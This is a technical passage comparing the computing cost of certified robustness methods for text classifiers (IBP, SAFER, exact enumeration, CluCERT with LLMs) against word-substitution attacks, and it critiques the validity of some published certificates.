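Huang and colleagues count two forward passes for an IBP certificate, one for the upper bounds and one for the lower, regardless of how many words the attacker may change. This count is slightly too low for their simplex method, which also runs every text with a single substitution through the first layer. There are at most 49 such texts for word swaps on SST and can be 722 for typos on AG News. Networks with attention or gates also need a little more computation, because bounding the product of two activations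 takes four multiplications instead of one.

SAFER needs 5,000 passes, 2,500 times as many as IBP, but passes through different models take different amounts of computation. If a small CNN applies 60,000 weights at each position of a text, one pass over a 215-word review takes about 26 million operations, counting each multiplication and each addition. The smaller standard version of BERT needs about 46 billion, roughly 1,800 times as many, for a review of 256 tokens (words and pieces of words).

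SAFER with BERT therefore takes over four million times as much arithmetic as IBP with that CNN. The vote accounts for a factor of 2,500 and the bigger model for a factor of 1,800. If SAFER used the same CNN, all 5,000 passes would take less arithmetic than three passes of BERT, so nobody needs to choose IBP to save computing time on a network of that size.

The amount of computation also depends on the type of random alteration. Masking 95% of the words leaves a copy as long as the original, because the mask symbols take up the same positions, while deleting 95% shortens it to about a twentieth of that length. BERT's computation is roughly proportional to length, so the 5,000 passes that CERT-ED uses at that deletion rate should take about as much computation as 250 passes on full reviews.

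### Measured running times

Computing certificates for the certified CNN of Jia and colleagues took 5 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews, or 5 milliseconds each. The genetic attack, which searches for a substitution that works instead of proving that none does, took over three hours on the same reviews, more than 2,000 times as long.

The 5 seconds can hardly include the time to run the language model that removes implausible synonyms. With up to eight substitutes per word, the model might have to score 1,700 alternatives for an average review, or 1.7 million for all 1,000 reviews. Jia and colleagues probably prepared the filtered lists beforehand. Anyone certifying new reviews would have to run the filter too, or certify against the larger, unfiltered lists.

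Linear relaxation is much slower. Shi and colleagues timed their transformer verifier on an Nvidia TITAN X graphics processor (GPU), using networks with hidden sizes of 64 and 128, a quarter of the sizes in their main experiments. The attacker could change only one word's vector at a time.

| Way of computing the bounds | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 12.4–12.6 s | 12.6–14.6 s |
| Backward only | 140–144 s | 178–181 s |
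| Combined | 24.0–26.4 s | 24.3–26.5 s |

The times appear to cover a search for the largest safe radius at every position in a sentence. If so, checking one fixed set of swaps would take a fraction of the time, and the gap between linear relaxation and IBP would be smaller than the one reported here.

The combined method is five to seven times faster than the backward one and gives almost the same bounds. Part of this speedup depends on the attacker being limited to a few words, because the matrices in the forward part have a block for each word the attacker may change.

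Even if the bounds were tight enough to use, scaling the method up to BERT would require storing about 2,300 times as much data, and longer texts would add to that. Each matrix would have 144 times as many entries because the hidden size would grow from 64 to 768. Increasing the number of layers from three to 12 would also create about 16 times as many pairs of layers to connect.

Wang and colleagues claim that their method, WordDP, is more than 30 times as efficient at inference as the state-of-the-art certified method, by which they presumably mean SAFER. They say that computing intersections of synonym sets greatly slows SAFER down.

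The complaint may be true of the program they ran, but it doesn't apply to the method, because the overlap between a word's neighbour set and those of its synonyms doesn't depend on the rest of the text. One can compute it once for the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 words, eight synonyms each and neighbour sets of 100, this requires 400,000 intersections and about 40 million look-ups, which should take an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. After that, finding the shift bound for a review takes one multiplication per word.

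Without the intersections, the two methods should take almost the same time when they draw the same number of texts, since WordDP makes n + 1 passes and SAFER makes n. A 30-fold speed advantage would then have to come from drawing fewer texts. Even if WordDP is faster, that is a poor reason to choose it while its proof has the gap described earlier.

### One film review with BERT

The times in this example are arithmetic, not measurements. They assume a 256-token review and one Nvidia B200, a data-centre GPU with a rated speed of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real programs never reach the rated speed, so suppose this one reaches 40% of it, or 900 trillion. If the GPU processes hundreds of copies at once, one pass then takes

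46 billion ÷ 900 trillion per second ≈ 0.05 milliseconds.

If the program sends one copy at a time, most of the delay comes from starting hundreds of small operations one after another, and the GPU is idle for nearly all of the delay. Suppose a pass takes 5 milliseconds this way.

| Passes | Method that uses this many | In large batches | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | SAFER | 0.3 s | 25 s |
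| 6,000 | RanMASK | 0.3 s | 30 s |
| 30,000 | CISS | 1.5 s | 2.5 min |
| 100,100 | Text-CRS | 5 s | 8 min |

The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but batching makes a hundredfold difference. Every smoothing method can batch its copies because they don't depend on each other's results. A SAFER certificate with BERT therefore takes little time on a modern GPU. Certifying all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take about two hours with SAFER's 5,000 copies per review and about a day and a half with Text-CRS's 100,100.

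### Certifying once and predicting every day

The two approaches also differ in how much computation an ordinary prediction takes, which can't be read from certificate times. This matters to a company that runs the classifier on every new input, whereas a researcher certifying a test set computes each certificate only once. An IBP-trained network predicts in one pass and needs two more if the owner wants a certificate. A smoothed classifier needs more than one pass even to predict, because its answer is the result of the vote.

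Certifying texts in advance doesn't avoid this computation. If an altered version of a certified review arrives, the company doesn't know which original it came from, so it has to hold another vote.

Suppose a service classifies a million reviews a day with BERT, under the same assumptions as above. One pass per review would take less than a minute of GPU time. These are the figures for a vote on every review:

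| Copies per review | GPU time per day |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 14 hours |
| 5,000 | 71 hours |
| 100,000 | 59 days |

At 100 copies, one GPU handles the load with plenty of spare capacity. At 5,000 the service needs three GPUs running continuously, and at 100,000 it needs 59. Voting over fewer copies takes less compute but leads to more abstentions.

Certifying incoming texts can also be useful. Ye and colleagues assume that synonymy is symmetric, so if an attacker can turn one text into another, the reverse swaps are also allowed. A certificate for the received text then also covers the original, which proves that the attacker's swaps didn't change the smoothed classifier's label. This check takes two passes per message with IBP and 5,000 with SAFER, though a small first batch of passes could pick out the messages for which a SAFER certificate is realistic.

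The check doesn't work with the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, whichever method produces the certificate. They compute the lists from the original text, which the company hasn't seen. Also, a word can be among another word's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true.

### The cost of training

With certified training, much of IBP's computation takes place before the classifier is in use. Jia and colleagues found that one epoch (one pass through the training data) took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Their main alternative, adding four random variants of every review to the training set, probably takes longer. It makes the set five times as large, so an epoch should take about five times as long. The resulting networks were also far less robust than those from certified training.

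IBP also needs more epochs. On IMDB, Ye and colleagues trained the IBP networks for 60 epochs and their own base classifier for 10. On Amazon, they used 100 and 20. SAFER's training replaces each text with a random copy without adding any texts, so its epochs should take about as long as ordinary ones. If each IBP epoch takes two to four times as long, IBP training takes 12 to 24 times as long as SAFER's on IMDB and 10 to 20 times as long on Amazon.

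IBP takes more computation to train than SAFER, but less in total if the owner needs many certificates. As a rough estimate, suppose both methods use the same CNN, there are 25,000 training reviews, and an ordinary training step takes as much computation as three forward passes. Training then takes the equivalent of 750,000 passes for SAFER and between 9 and 18 million for IBP. Each SAFER certificate takes 4,998 more passes than an IBP certificate, so SAFER's total exceeds IBP's after about 1,700 to 3,500 certificates, far fewer than the 25,000 needed to cover the IMDB test set.

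This trade-off does not arise with BERT, because nobody has shown that IBP training works on it. Smoothing also takes fairly little compute to set up on BERT. Ye and colleagues train only the top layer, so they avoid computing gradients for the rest of the network. Someone who already has a fine-tuned BERT model can reuse most of it.

The training figures exclude the search for good settings. Jia and colleagues had to choose how fast to widen the boxes and how heavily to weight the worst-case loss, and using full-sized boxes from the start lowered their CNN's certified accuracy by about five points. SAFER's main extra setting is the size of the neighbour sets. Testing each value requires another training run, so the extra compute IBP needs per run adds up during development.

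### Checking every text

If the perturbation set is small, one can run the model on every text in it instead of computing bounds or taking votes. The result is exact, with no failure probability. It applies to the model itself, without special training or random alterations, and the deployed model still answers in one pass.

Huang and colleagues give the size of the largest perturbation set in their test data for each number of changes.

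| Test set and kind of change | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible |

For up to three synonym swaps on SST, an exact check therefore takes at most 5,136 passes, almost the same as SAFER's 5,000, and most sentences need fewer. The check can also stop at the first text the model misclassifies, whereas a vote continues after a few copies are misclassified.

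The same arithmetic suggests that this is easy even with BERT. A 32-token sentence takes about 5.5 billion operations, so 5,136 such sentences would take around 0.03 seconds in large batches. Checking all 1,821 test sentences would take about a minute, even if each had the largest perturbation set. For this attacker, an owner has little reason to accept a looser or probabilistic certificate.

Exact checking stops working quickly as the texts get longer or the attacker gets more swaps. Huang and colleagues describe it as out of reach from six synonym swaps on SST, from four typos on SST and from three on AG News. For a median IMDB review, with about 10³¹ variants, suppose that 45 words can change and that each has four substitutes. The number of texts with at most d swaps is

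Σ C(45, i) × 4ⁱ, for i from 0 to d,

because the attacker chooses which i words to change and then one of four substitutes for each. The times below use the batched speed of BERT from the earlier example.

| Swaps allowed | Texts to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 16,021 | 0.8 s |
| 3 | 924,181 | 47 s |
| 4 | 39 million | 33 min |
| 5 | 1.3 billion | 18 hours |
| All 45 | about 3 × 10³¹ | hopeless |

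With one swap, enumeration needs far fewer passes than any smoothing method. With two, it needs three times as many as SAFER but still fewer than CISS or Text-CRS. With three or more, it needs more passes than any of them. Allowing a fourth swap multiplies the work by about 42, and a fifth by another 33. Yang and colleagues needed nearly two hours per review for three swaps with their own synonym lists, so 47 seconds may well be an underestimate.

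The number of passes IBP and SAFER need doesn't increase with the number of swaps, so their advantage is largest when the attacker may change every word in a long review.

### Large language models as base classifiers

With a large language model as the base classifier, even a thousand passes can take a lot of time or money. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 14 trillion operations to read a 100-token prompt if it uses all its weights for each token. A thousand such prompts would take around 16 seconds on the GPU in the earlier example, and 100,000 would take 26 minutes. If the owner instead pays a provider an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, a certificate that uses 1,000 prompts, or 100,000 tokens, costs 5 cents. That is affordable for an experiment, but a service that certifies a million messages a day would pay $50,000 a day.

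Wang and colleagues at the University of Exeter designed CluCERT, published in December 2025, to lower these costs. Their four-step procedure uses GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without access to its weights.

1. The language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and only the most important ones stay. Wang and colleagues call this step Refine.
2. The program hides random words of the shortened text and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, nearby word vectors and specialist word lists.
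3. It groups the copies by meaning, using sentence vectors from BERT, and discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the vote determines the label and how many changed words the certificate covers.

The second step saves the most time. Ji and colleagues' SelfDenoise has the language model fill in the hidden words of every copy, so each copy needs one call to write text and another to label it. CluCERT looks up synonyms instead, which removes the first call. Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes CluCERT about 6.8 times faster for 1,000 copies of one input. The speed more than doubles, even though the number of calls only halves, because a language model takes much longer to write a whole sentence than to answer "positive" or "negative".

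Certifying one input takes up to 1,000 labelling calls, one for each altered copy, plus a few to rank the words. Wang and colleagues list six example prompts for the ranking. Discarding copies before the model labels them should reduce the total. However, Wang and colleagues' algorithm draws one batch of copies to choose the label and another to certify it, so the total could approach 2,000 calls if each batch has 1,000 copies.

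Wang and colleagues plot certified accuracy as curves and summarize the results as an average certified radius, the average number of changed words that a certificate covers. They sampled 2,000 examples from each dataset, set α to 0.05 and added the same Refine step to the older methods.

| Method | Average radius, SST-2 | Average radius, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 |
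| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

These averages set an upper limit on certified accuracy. If the average of 1.58 covers all the sampled sentences, at most 53% of them can have a radius of three or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1.58. On AG News, at most 70% of items can have a radius of five or more. The actual shares are probably lower.

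There are strong reasons to doubt that these radii are valid certificates. Wang and colleagues set γ, the stability factor in their shift bound, to approximately the leading label's vote share. This is almost the same shortcut that makes RanMASK's certificates unreliable.

Two of the new steps add problems. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original. If changing one word alters the ranking, the language model may keep a different set of words, so one change to the original can become many changes to the shortened text.

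The grouping step is also unsafe, because the shift bound limits how many copies an attack can change but not which group the program keeps. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies fall into a positive group and 400 into a negative one. The program keeps the larger group, so the vote is unanimously positive. An attack that can change 20% of the copies could move 200 of them to the negative group. The program would then keep that group, and the vote would be unanimously negative, even though subtracting 20% from the original 100% vote leaves well over half.

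CluCERT may still be a useful defence. With the open model Vicuna as the base classifier, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 inputs against CluCERT, compared with 52.3% against RanMASK and 44.6% against SelfDenoise. On AG News the figures were 29.8%, 47.1% and 34.4%. These results measure resistance to one attack and don't make CluCERT's certificates valid.

For short texts and small budgets, exact checking may be a better use of language-model calls than random sampling. With the synonym table of Huang and colleagues, no SST sentence has more than 674 variants within two swaps. Labelling all of a sentence's variants takes fewer calls than labelling the 1,000 copies that CluCERT draws, and those copies give an average radius below two words. The exact check covers only synonyms in the table and requires the model to always give the same answer for the same text. Within those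 limits, it determines with certainty whether any variant changes the label, and each later prediction takes a single call.
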